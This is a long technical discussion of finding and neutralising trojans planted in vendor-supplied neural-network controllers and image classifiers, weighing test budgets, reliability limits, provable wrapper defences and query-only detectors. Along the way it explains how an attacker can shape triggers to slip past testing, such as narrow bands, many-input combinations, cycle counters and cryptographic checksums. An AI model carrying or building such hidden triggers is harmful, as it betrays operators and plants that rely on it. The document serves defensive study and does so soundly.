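A planned list of tests can be shorter than a random one. A covering array is a table of tests in which, for any *t* inputs, every combination of their values appears in at least one row. Any three of the pump station's sensors have 1,000 combinations of values, and each test covers only one of them, so an array needs at least 1,000 rows. Sarkar and Colbourn's bound guarantees that one exists with about 10,900. Their construction starts with about 9,900 random rows, which leave about 1,000 combinations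 uncovered across all sets of three sensors, and then adds a row for each. For combinations of six sensors, the bound is 17.6 million rows. Both bounds are about half the number of random tests needed for a 95% chance of covering every combination, and the array is certain to cover them all.

The savings are larger for on/off inputs. *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (Hiess and Kampel, 2025) proved that 18 tests are the minimum for covering every three-way combination of 20 switches, which have 1,048,576 possible settings. Ruling out 17 tests took almost 512 days of computation. An operator doesn't need to prove that an array is minimal, and can look up good arrays in published tables such as NIST's.

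Covering arrays come from software testing. Hiess and Kampel cite analyses of failure reports in which most failures involved at most four to six inputs. This is a useful guide to accidental failures, but an attacker can build a trigger that depends on seven. If each sensor has 10 levels, hitting a seven-sensor trigger takes about 30 million random queries, or 347 days at one query per second.

An attacker can also make the trigger narrower. If each of three readings must fall in a band covering 1% of its range instead of 10%, the probability that a random test hits the trigger drops from one in a thousand to one in a million, the same as for six sensors at 10 levels. A covering array that always uses the middle value of each level could miss such a trigger. The operator should pick a random value within each level instead, to have at least a chance of hitting it.

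Engineers use combinatorial tests to look for hardware trojans, which are malicious circuits hidden in a chip. Voyiatzis, Stefanidis and Kitsos tried these tests on trojans with activation patterns of various lengths in a module for AES, a standard encryption method. SBA Research's *Locating Hardware Trojans Using Combinatorial Testing for Cryptographic Circuits* (2022) describes a way to locate some trojans using only the test inputs and their results. Someone testing a chip this way has the same access as an operator with a sealed controller, but a chip's inputs are bits, so they don't need to be divided into levels.

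### Triggers that work only some of the time

In practice, a combination of three readings might cause a bad command in some plant states and not in others, which the discussion so far has not allowed for. Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, calculate how many queries it takes to find a trigger like this. They count a candidate trigger as working if it causes a bad command on at least a fraction *τ* of ordinary inputs, even if it is not the one the attacker planted.

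The paper studies image classifiers, where a trigger succeeds if the classifier returns the label the attacker wants. For the pump station, a candidate trigger could fix three readings, with the other 47 taken from an ordinary plant state. It succeeds if the pump speed falls outside an agreed band around the reference controller's command.

The simplest method is to draw *L* candidates at random and try each on *r* ordinary inputs. Let *ρ* be the share of candidates that work, and suppose that no candidate's success rate is closer than *η* to the threshold *τ*. Hwang and Seok prove that the method fails with probability at most *δ* if

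*L* = (1/*ρ*) ln(2/*δ*) and *r* = (1/(2*η*²)) ln(4*L*/*δ*),

both rounded up. The formula for *L* is the 3/*p* rule again, with a slightly larger constant because the method can fail in two ways. It may never draw a working candidate, or it may misjudge one of those it draws.

Suppose one candidate in 1,000 works. Working candidates succeed at least 90% of the time and all others at most 50%, so *τ* can be 0.7 and *η* 0.2. With *δ* at 5%, the operator draws 3,689 candidates and tries each 158 times, which takes about 583,000 queries, or 6.7 days. The operator could avoid many of these queries by dropping candidates that fail their first few trials. Guided search and rare-event simulation, which use earlier answers to choose later queries, may reduce the number further.

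Hwang and Seok's main result concerns how much an operator can gain by adapting to earlier answers. They construct two families of trojaned models, FAST and SLOW, with *H* models in each. The operator knows what all *H* models look like and has to find the trigger of the one they received. Each model has a single working trigger, different from all the others. For every pairing of a model with a candidate, the success rate is the same in both families. Each query also returns each label equally often in both, if one picks the model at random. Yet the best possible strategies need very different numbers of queries in the worst case:

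FAST: log₂(2*H*/3)

SLOW: *H*/3 − 1

These formulas hold for *H* = 12, 24, 48 and so on, doubling each time. With about 1.6 million models, FAST takes 20 queries and SLOW takes 524,287, which at one query per second is 20 seconds for FAST and about six days for SLOW.

The difference comes from the labels that the models return when a trigger fails. In FAST, each such label gives a new binary digit of the model's number, so every answer halves the list of suspects. In SLOW, the first query can also halve the list, but later queries split the suspects in almost the same way, so in the worst case each removes only about one more.

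Hwang and Seok also trained real image classifiers to behave this way, for *H* = 12, 24 and 48. The classifiers gave the intended label in all 6,048 checks. With 48 models, FAST needed 5 queries and SLOW needed 15. If the operator learns only whether the attacker's label appeared, both need 47, because each failed query rules out only one model.

An operator therefore can't judge from success rates alone how hard a trigger will be to find. The quick search in FAST also depends on wrong guesses revealing something about the trigger, and an attacker has no reason to build a trojan that allows this. With the checksum trojan, for instance, each failed query rules out only the candidate the operator just tried.

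The formulas for *L* and *r* carry over from labels to continuous commands, because they need only a yes or no for each trial. Hwang and Seok also prove that richer feedback never increases the number of queries the best strategy needs, provided the operator can compute the poorer feedback from it. For example, an operator who sees a pump speed to five digits can still check only whether it is in the agreed band, so the extra precision can't increase that number. Whether it reduces the number depends on whether near misses change the command, as they may do slightly in the robot with the blurred trigger.

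The exact query counts for FAST and SLOW do not carry over to vendor-supplied controllers, because they rely on five labels and a complete list of suspects, which no plant operator has. The proof about richer feedback assumes that each answer depends only on the model and the current query, so it applies to a controller with memory only if the controller is reset before every query.

### What rollouts change

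The 3/*p* rule applies only to independent tests, and successive moments in a rollout are far from independent. A ten-minute rollout of the pump station contains 600 inputs, but the tank level hardly changes from one second to the next. The operator should count whole rollouts, each with its own random starting state and disturbances, and let *p* be the chance that a rollout activates the trojan at some point. Three thousand clean rollouts then show that *p* is below about 1 in 1,000.

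If the trigger condition usually lasts for a minute once it occurs, the station could spend as much as 1 time step in 10,000 in a triggered state. Treating all 1.8 million time steps as separate tests would suggest a limit of 1 in 600,000, which is 60 times lower.

Rollouts also take longer. Running 3,000 ten-minute rollouts in real time takes three weeks. A simulator that runs 100 times faster reduces this to five hours, but only if the controller can keep up, and a sealed unit with a fixed one-second cycle can't.

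Rollouts can activate triggers that unfold over time. Suppose a trojan activates after a particular sequence of ten moves in the target level, each up or down, at 30-second intervals. If the operator moves the target up or down at random every 30 seconds, a five-minute rollout has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the sequence. A 95% chance of at least one match takes 3,067 rollouts, or 11 days in real time. The same chance of matching a 20-move sequence would take about 60 years. Rollouts that hold the target constant will never produce either sequence.

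A rollout can also show harm that a single query does not. A pump speed 3% above normal looks like imitation error, but over several hours it could overfill the tank.

A good controller keeps the tank near its target level, so rollouts that start from normal conditions almost never reach an empty tank. Rollouts of a better controller explore less of its input space. The operator can instead start rollouts from extreme states, with the tank nearly empty or a valve stuck. The operator still has to use free queries to test physically impossible readings, such as a negative flow.

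### Inputs that the test bench never varies

A controller may receive more information than the 50 sensor readings. It might have a clock, a counter of operating hours or restarts, or a network port for maintenance messages. If the trojan depends on one of these and the operator never varies it during testing, the probability of hitting the trigger is zero however many tests are run.

A trojan could count cycles and activate after ten million of them. At one cycle per second, it would activate 116 days after installation. Resetting the controller before each query is otherwise good practice, but it restarts the count.

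Varying the neglected input can make an otherwise impossible search short. If the operator can set the controller's clock, they can give each test a random date from the next 20 years. Each test then has a 1 in 7,305 chance of triggering a trojan that is active on only one of those days, so about 21,900 queries, which take six hours, will probably find it. If the trojan also requires three sensors to be at particular levels, the search takes 1,000 times as long.

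It is better to disconnect some inputs than to test them. For example, a trigger might be a secret 32-bit code in a maintenance message, which would take about 400 years to find by sending one random message per second. Disconnecting the maintenance port protects the plant from that trigger immediately. The operator should therefore list everything the controller can read or remember, including what survives a restart, before calculating how many tests to run. If the unit is sealed, the operator has to rely on the supplier for part of this list.

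### The limits of reliability testing

Safety engineers met the same arithmetic long before anyone planted trojans in neural networks. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software that must fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. If *p* is the chance of failure per input and the software handles *K* inputs per hour, the chance of at least one failure in *t* hours is

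1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷᵗ.

A system that barely meets the requirement fails on average once every ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would take 114 years on average to produce one failure. Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded that testing software as a black box cannot show that it is this reliable.

Slower systems receive fewer inputs per hour and so need fewer tests. For software that receives one input per second, like the pump station's controller, and a test bench that runs ten inputs per second, the paper's table gives an expected time of 114,000 years. A system that makes one decision an hour would need 32 years at the same test speed.

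Buying several controllers and letting them vote does not avoid this testing. The benefit depends on how often different versions fail on the same input, and Butler and Finelli show that measuring that rate directly takes as much testing as the original problem. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program, written to the same specification, on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

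Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They asked what someone with no prior opinion should believe after a system has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the probability that it survives another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about a 10% chance of lasting a year. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, it must first be observed running for a billion hours without failure. Someone with good reasons to trust the design can start with more confidence, but most of their final confidence then comes from those reasons and very little from the test.

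Software that nobody has sabotaged also commonly contains faults that very rarely cause errors. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. A trojan with an equally rare trigger would be one of many such faults.

These results are, if anything, too optimistic for an operator worried about trojans. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure applies only to the environment where it was measured, and that test inputs have to represent real use. For accidental faults, past operation is a reasonable guide to real use. An attacker who can send the trigger changes the environment on purpose, so even a million years of clean operation would not put an upper limit on the probability of an attack.

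Many plants have less strict safety requirements than an aircraft, so testing can provide more of the evidence they need. To show with 95% confidence that ordinary operation causes a dangerous command less than once in ten years, the operator needs about 30 years of operation without one. A simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than real time can cover this in about 11 days.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledge that cheap computing has made much longer test campaigns possible, but add that the main doubts then shift to the test equipment and whatever decides whether an output was correct. For the pump station, these are the simulator and the reference controller. Littlewood and Strigini also reject a view others had attributed to them, that testing stops being useful at some fixed number. The limit depends on the system and on how much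 testing someone can pay for.

One of their examples is the protection system of the British nuclear power station Sizewell B, which had to fail less than once in every ten million times it was needed. By the 3/*p* rule, demonstrating this takes 30 million clean tests, or about a year at one per second. Another is a newer British reactor design with a requirement of one in a billion, which would take 95 years to demonstrate at the same rate. IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related control systems, recommends statistical testing for software but, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, also acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

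Test results also no longer apply once the software changes. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in the repaired program is to run it for a long time without failure. The same is true when a vendor updates a learned controller. An operator who has spent 386 days covering every six-sensor combination has to start over, unless they can show that the new version gives the same commands as the old one.

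## Proofs that a simple control law can be protected

An operator can make a trojan harmless without finding it if the correct control law is simple enough. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing hands, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there were none. Their method works even against the trojans that the 2022 proof showed to be undetectable to anyone who can only make queries.

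### Removing a trojan without finding it

Suppose the correct pump speed is a linear function of the readings: each reading times a fixed gain, plus a constant. The operator places a small program of their own, a wrapper, between the sensors and the controller. When a set of readings *x*\* arrives, the wrapper does not pass it on. It does the following instead:

1. It draws a random input *x*, evenly from the whole permitted range.
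2. It extends a line from *x*\* through *x* to the edge of the range, and picks a second random point *x*′ on that line.
3. It queries the controller at *x* and *x*′, and extrapolates from the two answers back to *x*\*.
4. It repeats this many times, drops pairs of points that lie too close together, and sends the median of the estimates to the pump.

If *r* and *r*′ are the distances of the two points from *x*\*, and *f* is the supplied controller, each estimate is

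(*r* *f*(*x*′) − *r*′ *f*(*x*)) / (*r* − *r*′).

For a linear law, this gives exactly the right command at *x*\*. An attacker can send a correctly signed trigger, but the controller never receives it. The wrapper's queries are random, so each has only a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of matching a 128-bit checksum. They will sometimes hit a coarse trigger, but one that covers 1 in 1,000 inputs spoils only about one pair in 500, and these few bad estimates hardly move the median.

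The difficult part of the proof is choosing *x*′. It has to be as evenly distributed over the whole range as *x* is, because the operator knows only that the controller is right on most inputs. With 50 inputs, nearly all of the range's volume is far from any given point, so *x*′ should usually be far from *x*\*. The correct rule is to draw a number *V* evenly between 0 and 1 and go a fraction *V*^(1/50) of the way from *x*\* to the edge. Half of all points then lie between 97.3% and 99.4% of the way. Picking *x*′ evenly along the line would put too many points near *x*\*, where the attacker may have corrupted the answers.

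### What the guarantee costs

The theorem has three conditions, in which *n* is the number of inputs and *δ* the error the operator can tolerate:

- On at least 99% of inputs, the correct command is within *δ*/20*n* of some linear law.
- On at least 99% of inputs, the supplied controller is within *δ*/20*n* of the correct command.
- Inputs are evenly distributed over a convex range, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points.

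At every input, including one the attacker picks, the wrapper's command is then within *δ* of the linear law, except with probability at most 4*e*⁻ˢ. The operator chooses *s*, and the wrapper makes at most 640*s* queries per command, however many inputs the controller has.

At *s* = 20 this means 12,800 queries per command. With one command a second, the bound allows about one failure every four years. An ordinary computer can run a network of 100,000 weights 12,800 times a second, but a sealed unit that answers one query a second would need three and a half hours for each command.

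The accuracy condition is much harder to meet. With 50 inputs and a tolerance of 5% of the output range, *δ*/20*n* is 0.005% of the range. The condition is this strict because the wrapper extrapolates a long way from two points that are typically only about 2% of the line's length apart. If they lie 99% and 97% of the way to the edge, the formula multiplies their answers by about 49, with opposite signs. Errors of 0.005% in opposite directions then produce an error of 0.49%. The proof also allows for closer pairs, which magnify errors about four times as much, and for errors in both the linear law and the controller.

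The controller's output must also have fine enough resolution. A 16-bit output has steps of 0.0015% of the range, which is sufficient. If the output is in whole percent, rounding alone causes an error of up to half a percent, which is a hundred times the limit.

Goldwasser and colleagues note that an attacker can still choose where the command falls within the tolerance. Feedback limits the damage. For example, if a law raises the pump from standstill to full speed as the tank level falls by 2 metres, a 5% error in speed shifts the level at which the tank settles by at most 10 cm.

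A second version of the wrapper removes any steady bias by measuring the controller's average error against trusted examples of correct commands and subtracting it. The commands are then right on average at every input, although an attacker can still make them fluctuate. However, the proved bound is of little use at the pump station's size. By the constants in the proof, keeping the error within 50 times the controller's own, with a failure chance of one in 1,000, would take about 90 million trusted examples per command.

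The method also works for polynomial control laws, such as those with squares or products of readings. For a polynomial of degree *d*, the wrapper queries *d* + 1 points on each line and fits a curve through the answers. The number of queries stays moderate, but the required accuracy becomes extreme.

| Correct law (50 inputs) | Points per line | Share of inputs where the controller may be wrong | Accuracy needed on the rest, for a 5% tolerance | Queries per command, for a failure chance of 1 in 100 million |
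|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 1% | 1 part in 20,000 | 12,800 |
| Degree 2 | 3 | 2.5% | 1 part in 20 billion | 11,100 |
| Degree 3 | 4 | 1.7% | 1 part in 4 quadrillion | 14,700 |

The accuracy for degree 3 is close to the rounding error of ordinary 64-bit arithmetic.

A cleverer wrapper could improve the constants but not eliminate this growth. Suppose the permitted range is a ball of radius 1 in 50 dimensions. One possible law always gives 0, and another gives 1 minus the squared distance from the centre. They differ by 1 at the centre but by less than 0.03 on half of all inputs. A supplied controller that always outputs 0 is therefore nearly correct under either law, and querying it cannot reveal which command is right at the centre.

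### Which controllers qualify

A conventional feedback law without limits is linear, so it meets the first condition exactly. But an operator who knows that a linear law is good enough has little reason to buy a neural network. A network trained to imitate such a law may also fail the second condition. Younesi and colleagues' robot network had an accumulated tracking error 5.5% above the original's. This doesn't measure the error in single commands, but it does not suggest a match to within 0.005%.

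With 50 inputs, the operator can instead query the controller at a few thousand random points, fit a linear law by a method that resists outliers, and run the plant on the fitted law. This takes fewer queries than the wrapper needs for one command. The wrapper has the advantage only when there are very many inputs, but the required accuracy rises with their number. With 10,000 inputs and the same 5% tolerance, the controller would have to be accurate to 0.000025% of its range, far finer than a 16-bit output can represent.

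Saturation breaks the linearity condition. A pump cannot run below 0% or above 100%, so a real controller cuts off the linear law at both ends. If the tank is 10 metres deep and the speed goes from zero to full over 2 metres of level, 80% of random levels give a speed of either 0% or 100%, and no single linear law fits both these extremes and the slope between them. The operator could ask the supplier for the command before the cut-off, run the wrapper on that, and apply the limits afterwards.

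Many controllers also switch between modes, for example when a valve closes. If the law is linear within each mode and the operator knows what selects the mode, they can run a separate wrapper for each one. But ten valves that are each open or closed can produce 1,024 modes, and the controller must meet the accuracy condition in each mode. An overall error rate below 1% doesn't guarantee this, because the controller could be wrong on every input in a mode that covers 0.1% of inputs.

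The assumption of evenly distributed inputs fits plants badly. If each of the 50 readings is drawn evenly from its range, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one falls in the outer tenth of its range. Many such inputs are physically impossible, such as full flow with the pump stopped. Operating data doesn't include them, so a network trained on that data may produce poor outputs for them, with or without a trojan. The operator can choose a smaller convex region around normal operation, but the wrapper then protects only inputs in that region, and the interface has to reject all others.

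If the controller keeps a running sum of past errors, as the two-gain law does, the sum has to count as an input. The operator also needs a second copy of the controller or a reset before each query. For a controller that uses five minutes of past readings in some unknown way, *n* rises from 50 to 15,000.

The operator can test the second condition. By the 3/*p* rule, if 300 random comparisons with trusted commands are all within the limit, the operator can be 95% confident that the controller is wrong on at most 1% of inputs. But Goldwasser and colleagues treat the shape of the correct law as the one security assumption, and the operator must usually justify it from knowledge of the plant. Some such assumption is unavoidable. They show that if the correct answers follow no pattern, a suspect model saves nothing over training a new one, because its answers at other inputs carry no information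 about the answer at *x*\*.

### Controllers with on/off inputs

For some controllers whose inputs are all on/off switches, the operator can build a complete clean replacement. Any yes/no rule on the switches can be written as a weighted sum of parities, where a parity records whether an even or odd number of switches in some group is on. The operator can build the replacement if every parity that occurs in the correct rule has a large enough weight, which is true of any rule that depends on only a few of the switches.

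The operator first queries the supplied controller to list the parities with large weights, using the Goldreich–Levin algorithm to avoid checking every parity. The operator then discards the controller's weights and estimates new ones from trusted examples of correct behaviour. Every sufficiently accurate controller gives the same list, except with negligible probability, so a trojan has practically no influence on the replacement.

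If a pump's start rule depends on five of 50 switches, each weight is at least 1/16. The guarantee then holds only if the supplied controller is wrong on at most one in about 37,000 switch settings. It doesn't cover a trojan that triggers on more settings than that, but about 110,000 random tests would give a 95% chance of hitting one. As with the wrapper, the proof assumes that all switch settings are equally likely.

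### Averaging over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing, which Goldwasser and colleagues suggested in their 2022 paper on undetectable trojans, is a simpler kind of wrapper that averages the model's outputs over noisy copies of the input. They proved that, however malicious the model, the averaged output changes little between two inputs that are close together relative to the noise. The average is accurate only if the correct control law also changes smoothly. More noise protects against larger triggers but blurs the output more.

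Smoothing works well against the checksum trojan in the last digits of the readings. A little noise scrambles those digits, so almost no noisy copy still matches the pattern. Smoothing needs few queries, and the number does not grow with the number of inputs. The operator can also measure the loss of accuracy on ordinary data.

Like rounding, averaging over noisy queries fails when the trigger covers a whole neighbourhood, because the average is then the trojan's command. An attacker can corrupt a large neighbourhood without affecting overall accuracy, because even a large neighbourhood contains few of the possible inputs. With 50 readings, a region that extends 10% of the range to either side of a chosen point in each reading contains about one in 10³⁵ of all inputs. The wrapper for linear laws avoids this problem by spreading its queries over the entire range.

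For the robot with a trigger at its charging station, the protection depends heavily on the amount of noise. When the robot stands in the middle of the 20 cm square, noise with a standard deviation of 3 cm in each direction leaves 99.8% of the copies inside. With 40 cm of noise, only 4% stay inside, and the trojan that stops the robot has little effect on the average. If the trojan instead multiplies speed by ten, those 4% still raise the average speed by about 35%, so a median would be safer. The robot can tolerate this much noise because its original law for forward speed is linear in position, so errors in opposite directions cancel. A law with a sharp switch, such as one that stops the pump below a certain level, would lose precision near the switch.

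The attacker may also know how much noise the operator adds, and choose a trigger that changes the input by more than that. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore recommend caution with smoothing and say the operator should catch larger changes by other means, such as plausibility checks.

### When chance picks the trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, make nearly the opposite assumptions. The attacker may choose the clean controller and the distribution of inputs, but has no control over the trigger. They describe a game with four steps, for controllers that answer only yes or no:

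1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an input distribution and a clean controller *f* from a known class.
2. Chance draws the trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker builds a trojaned controller *f*\* that gives the wrong answer at *x*\* and differs from *f* on at most a share *ε* of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, each with probability 1/2, and has to decide which.

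To check an input, the defender predicts what the controller should output, using only its outputs on other inputs. The defender queries the controller on a batch of random inputs and runs a learning algorithm on the results to predict the output for the input being checked. They repeat this with fresh batches and reject the input as a trigger if most predictions differ from the controller's actual output.

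Larger batches give better predictions but are more likely to include a corrupted answer. Christiano and colleagues set the batch size at about 1/(5*ε*), so that at most one batch in five contains a corrupted answer.

How well the predictions work depends on the class's VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which controllers in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For rules of the form "run the pump if the level is below *c*", the VC dimension is 1. At any one level, some such rule runs the pump and another stops it, but no rule runs the pump at the higher of two levels and stops it at the lower. For linear yes/no rules on 50 readings, the VC dimension is 51.

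With VC dimension *d*, the defender can win the game with probability at least

1 − 15*dε*,

and for any method there is an attacker who limits that probability to 1 − (*d* − 1)*ε*/2, or to 1/2 if that is larger. The best achievable confidence is thus 1 minus a constant times *dε*. For linear rules on 50 readings, Christiano and colleagues' bound gives 99% confidence if the trojan affects at most one input in 76,500. The defence works best against rare triggers, which random tests are least likely to hit. An operator with a reference controller can look for more common ones with about 230,000 random queries.

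Each batch in this example has about 15,300 inputs, and it takes about 1,000 batches to make errors in the vote unlikely. At one query per second, collecting the batches takes 177 days, but the operator can do so before installation and reuse them. Even so, the bound allows false alarms on up to 0.67% of ordinary inputs, or 576 a day at the pump station. Lowering that limit to one a day would require about 8.8 million inputs per batch.

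This argument requires only the clean controller to belong to the class, so it covers a linear rule with a trojan added in ordinary program code. But the clean controller must match some rule in the class exactly. A neural network that approximates a linear rule does not, so the operator would have to use a class of networks instead. For networks as large as the robot's, the VC dimension of such a class can exceed 100,000. At 100,000, 99% confidence requires a trojan that affects at most one input in 150 million.

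The method also requires a yes/no output, but a pump speed is a number. The operator could apply the method to a question such as whether the speed is above 50%, but would miss changes that do not cross that threshold. Christiano and colleagues only sketch a definition for numerical outputs.

The game gives the defender a full description of the controller, but learn-and-vote uses only random samples and the controller's answer at the input being checked. An operator with query-only access can therefore apply it if they know the input distribution. Another of the paper's defences, for decision trees, does require the description. A decision tree reaches an answer through a series of yes/no questions about the input, and the defence flags any input whose path through the tree is unusually long. This takes no more time than running the tree once.

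The general bound ignores computing time, and the learning algorithm behind it takes exponentially long. Classes that a fast algorithm can learn, including linear rules, also have a fast defence. For general programs of moderate size, Christiano and colleagues prove that no fast defence works, even if it has the program's full description and the trigger is chosen at random. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and uses obfuscation, which rewrites a program to hide how it works.

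An attacker who chooses the trigger can escape learn-and-vote entirely, because the prediction error is small on average over random inputs, but the attacker can pick an input where the prediction fails. Suppose every clean controller in the class stops the pump at exactly one combination of readings and runs it at all others, which gives the class a VC dimension of only 1. The defender examines a controller that stops at combination *A*. Random samples will almost never include *A*, so learn-and-vote predicts that the pump should run there. The stop could be legitimate, or it could be a trojan in a controller that should stop only at *B*. If the attacker can choose both the trigger and a clean controller to suit it, the defender can do no better than guess.

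Assuming a random trigger would suit an attacker who knows the plant's state tomorrow but cannot influence it, and who sends a tampered update that misbehaves in that state. The assumption does not suit an attacker who can send a prearranged sequence of target levels or forge a sensor reading.

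## Experiments with query-only detectors for image classifiers

Most experiments with query-only detection have used image classifiers, networks that take a picture and return one class from a fixed list, such as types of traffic sign. To plant a trojan, the attacker typically adds a small pattern to some of the training pictures and labels those pictures with one class, the target class. The trained network still recognises ordinary pictures, but assigns almost any picture with the pattern to the target class. Because the network learns this trojan from examples, its answers may contain clues that a trojan triggered by a cryptographic check would not leave.

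### Reconstructing a trigger from probabilities

Many detectors build on Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method that needs the network's weights. For each class, it computes the smallest pattern that makes the network assign nearly all pictures to that class. This pattern usually has to be fairly large in a clean network, but something like the trigger is enough in a trojaned one. Neural Cleanse therefore flags any class whose pattern is much smaller than the others.

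Dong, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data*, do the same with queries. Their method, B3D, describes a candidate trigger by a mask *m*, which marks the pixels to overwrite, and a pattern *p*, which gives their new colours. For each class *c*, it tries to minimise

*F* = Σ ℓ(*c*, *f*((1 − *m*)*x* + *mp*)) + *λ*|*m*|.

The sum runs over a batch of clean pictures *x*. The term ℓ is small when the network *f* gives class *c* a high probability, |*m*| is the size of the mask, and *λ* is the weight given to that size.

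Someone with the weights can compute the gradient of *F*, which shows how to change each pixel to reduce it. B3D estimates the gradient instead. It gives every pixel a probability *q* of belonging to the mask, draws 50 random masks *m*₁ to *m*₅₀ with these probabilities, and measures *F* for each. The estimate is

(1/50) Σ *F*(*m*ⱼ) × 2(*m*ⱼ − *q*).

Pixels that appear more often in masks with a low *F* get a higher probability in the next step. B3D then adjusts the colours similarly, using another 50 random variations, and repeats both steps until *F* stops falling.

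Each step takes 100 measurements of *F*, and each measurement takes one query per picture in the batch. With 32 pictures in a batch, that would be 3,200 queries per step for each class. Dong and colleagues don't report the total number of queries.

In tests on 572 networks trained on three image datasets, B3D missed 11 of the 429 trojaned networks and wrongly flagged 2 of the 143 clean ones. Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged 10 of the same clean networks, even though it had access to their weights. The main triggers were small squares, ranging from a single pixel to 15 by 15 pixels in larger images.

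B3D used between 500 and 12,630 clean images, depending on the dataset. A variant with synthetic images did almost as well. Dong and colleagues could make small synthetic images from random noise, but they needed an image generator for larger ones.

### Detection from labels alone

B3D needs the probability of every class, whereas *AEVA* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2021) uses only the final label and 40 clean pictures per class. Most small changes to a picture don't affect its label, so AEVA first blends the picture with one from the suspected target class until the mixture lies almost exactly on the boundary between the two labels. It then adds random disturbances to the mixture and records which ones produce the target label. The average of those disturbances minus the average of the rest points roughly along the gradient.

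AEVA uses these estimates to find a small change that makes the network assign the picture to the target class. The change tends to spread over many pixels in a clean network, but in a trojaned one it often concentrates where the trigger would be, which produces a high peak in the map of changes.

In a sample of 1,000 maps, about 47% of the peaks for trojaned classes fell within the range for clean classes, so one picture is not enough to decide whether a class is trojaned. Guo and colleagues take the highest peak over several pictures. If six pictures are independent, the chance that all six peaks from a trojaned class fall within the clean range is 0.47⁶, or about 1%. The pictures may not be independent if they share a weakness of the network.

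Across three datasets and four kinds of attack, AEVA identified 86.7% to 100% of trojaned networks, counting only those where it named the right target class and no other. It also flagged 0.8% to 4.6% of clean networks. Guo and colleagues chose the alarm threshold using a separate set of clean and trojaned networks, which an operator with one sealed controller does not have.

The method also takes many queries. Each gradient estimate uses 200 disturbances, and with ten classes, AEVA examines 360 pictures for each possible target class. Even one estimate per picture therefore requires 720,000 queries, which would take more than eight days at the pump station's rate of one query per second.

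Large triggers weaken the peak, and having several target classes makes the comparison between classes less reliable. A faint trigger spread over the whole picture produces no peak, but Guo and colleagues found that after training with such a trigger, slight random noise changed the network's answer for 67.8% of ordinary pictures, compared with 0.2% for a clean network. An operator can check for this sensitivity to noise with little effort.

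### Rare-event simulation

Both methods follow an estimated gradient. Rare-event simulation needs none, and tries to reach an improbable event through a series of more probable ones. Suppose a random input triggers the pump station's trojan with probability one in a billion. By the 3/*p* rule, independent tests would take 95 years at one per second. The most common variant, importance splitting, works as follows:

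1. Draw 1,000 random inputs and score each by how far the supplied controller's command is from the reference controller's.
2. Keep the 100 inputs with the highest scores. The lowest score among them becomes the first threshold, which a random input exceeds with a probability of about 1/10.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 1,000 inputs again. Change each copy in small random steps, and undo any step that takes its score below the threshold.
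4. Score the new inputs, set a higher threshold, and repeat.

Each round contributes a factor of 1/10, so nine rounds reach an event with probability

(1/10)⁹ = 10⁻⁹.

With 20 steps per copy, the first round takes 1,000 queries and the other eight take 20,000 each. The total is 161,000 queries, which take just under two days.

This works only if the score rises as an input approaches the trigger. If a near miss produces exactly the clean command, as with the checksum trojan, each round just keeps the inputs with the largest imitation errors, which need not be any closer to the trigger. The 161,000 queries are then no better than random ones, which would have about a 1 in 6,200 chance of finding the trigger. If near misses to a learned trigger also change the command, this helps only once the search gets close enough to reach them.

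*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) uses importance splitting to test whether random disturbances make a network fail more often than a set limit. *REStore* (Le Roux, Kallas and Furon, 2024) uses the same technique to judge whether a classifier is trojaned, reconstruct the trigger, and remove it from incoming pictures. It can work with raw scores, probabilities or only the top label, and it trains no additional models. Le Roux and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits, small photographs and faces, and say it performs nearly as well as more complex defences.

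### A smoother measure of success

A search can also aim directly at what makes a trigger useful, its attack success rate. This is the share of pictures that it sends to the target class. The rate changes only when a picture switches class, so a search cannot see small improvements. Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *DeBackdoor*, replace it with a smooth score. For each picture, they take the margin *δ*, the target class's probability minus the highest probability of any other class. The score is the average over all pictures of

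1 / (1 + *e*^(−*λδ*)),

where *λ* controls how sharply the score rises when the target class takes the lead.

DeBackdoor improves the trigger by simulated annealing. It makes a small random change to the trigger and keeps the change if it raises the score. Early in the search, it also accepts some changes that lower the score, to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre trigger.

The method needs only 32 clean pictures, but it runs 10,000 steps per class, so it evaluates at least 320,000 altered pictures for each class, or 3.2 million for ten classes. A graphics processor takes about a minute per class, but a sealed unit that answers one query a second would take at least 37 days for all ten.

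| Method | Output it needs | Clean pictures | Queries | Trojaned networks caught, by test set | Clean networks flagged, by test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B3D | All class probabilities | 500 to 12,630, or synthetic ones | 100 per step for each class and picture in the batch | 95–100% | 0–4% |
| AEVA | Top label | 40 per class | At least 720,000 for ten classes | 87–100% | 0.8–4.6% |
| DeBackdoor | All class probabilities | 32 | At least 320,000 per class | 74–100% | 0–4% |

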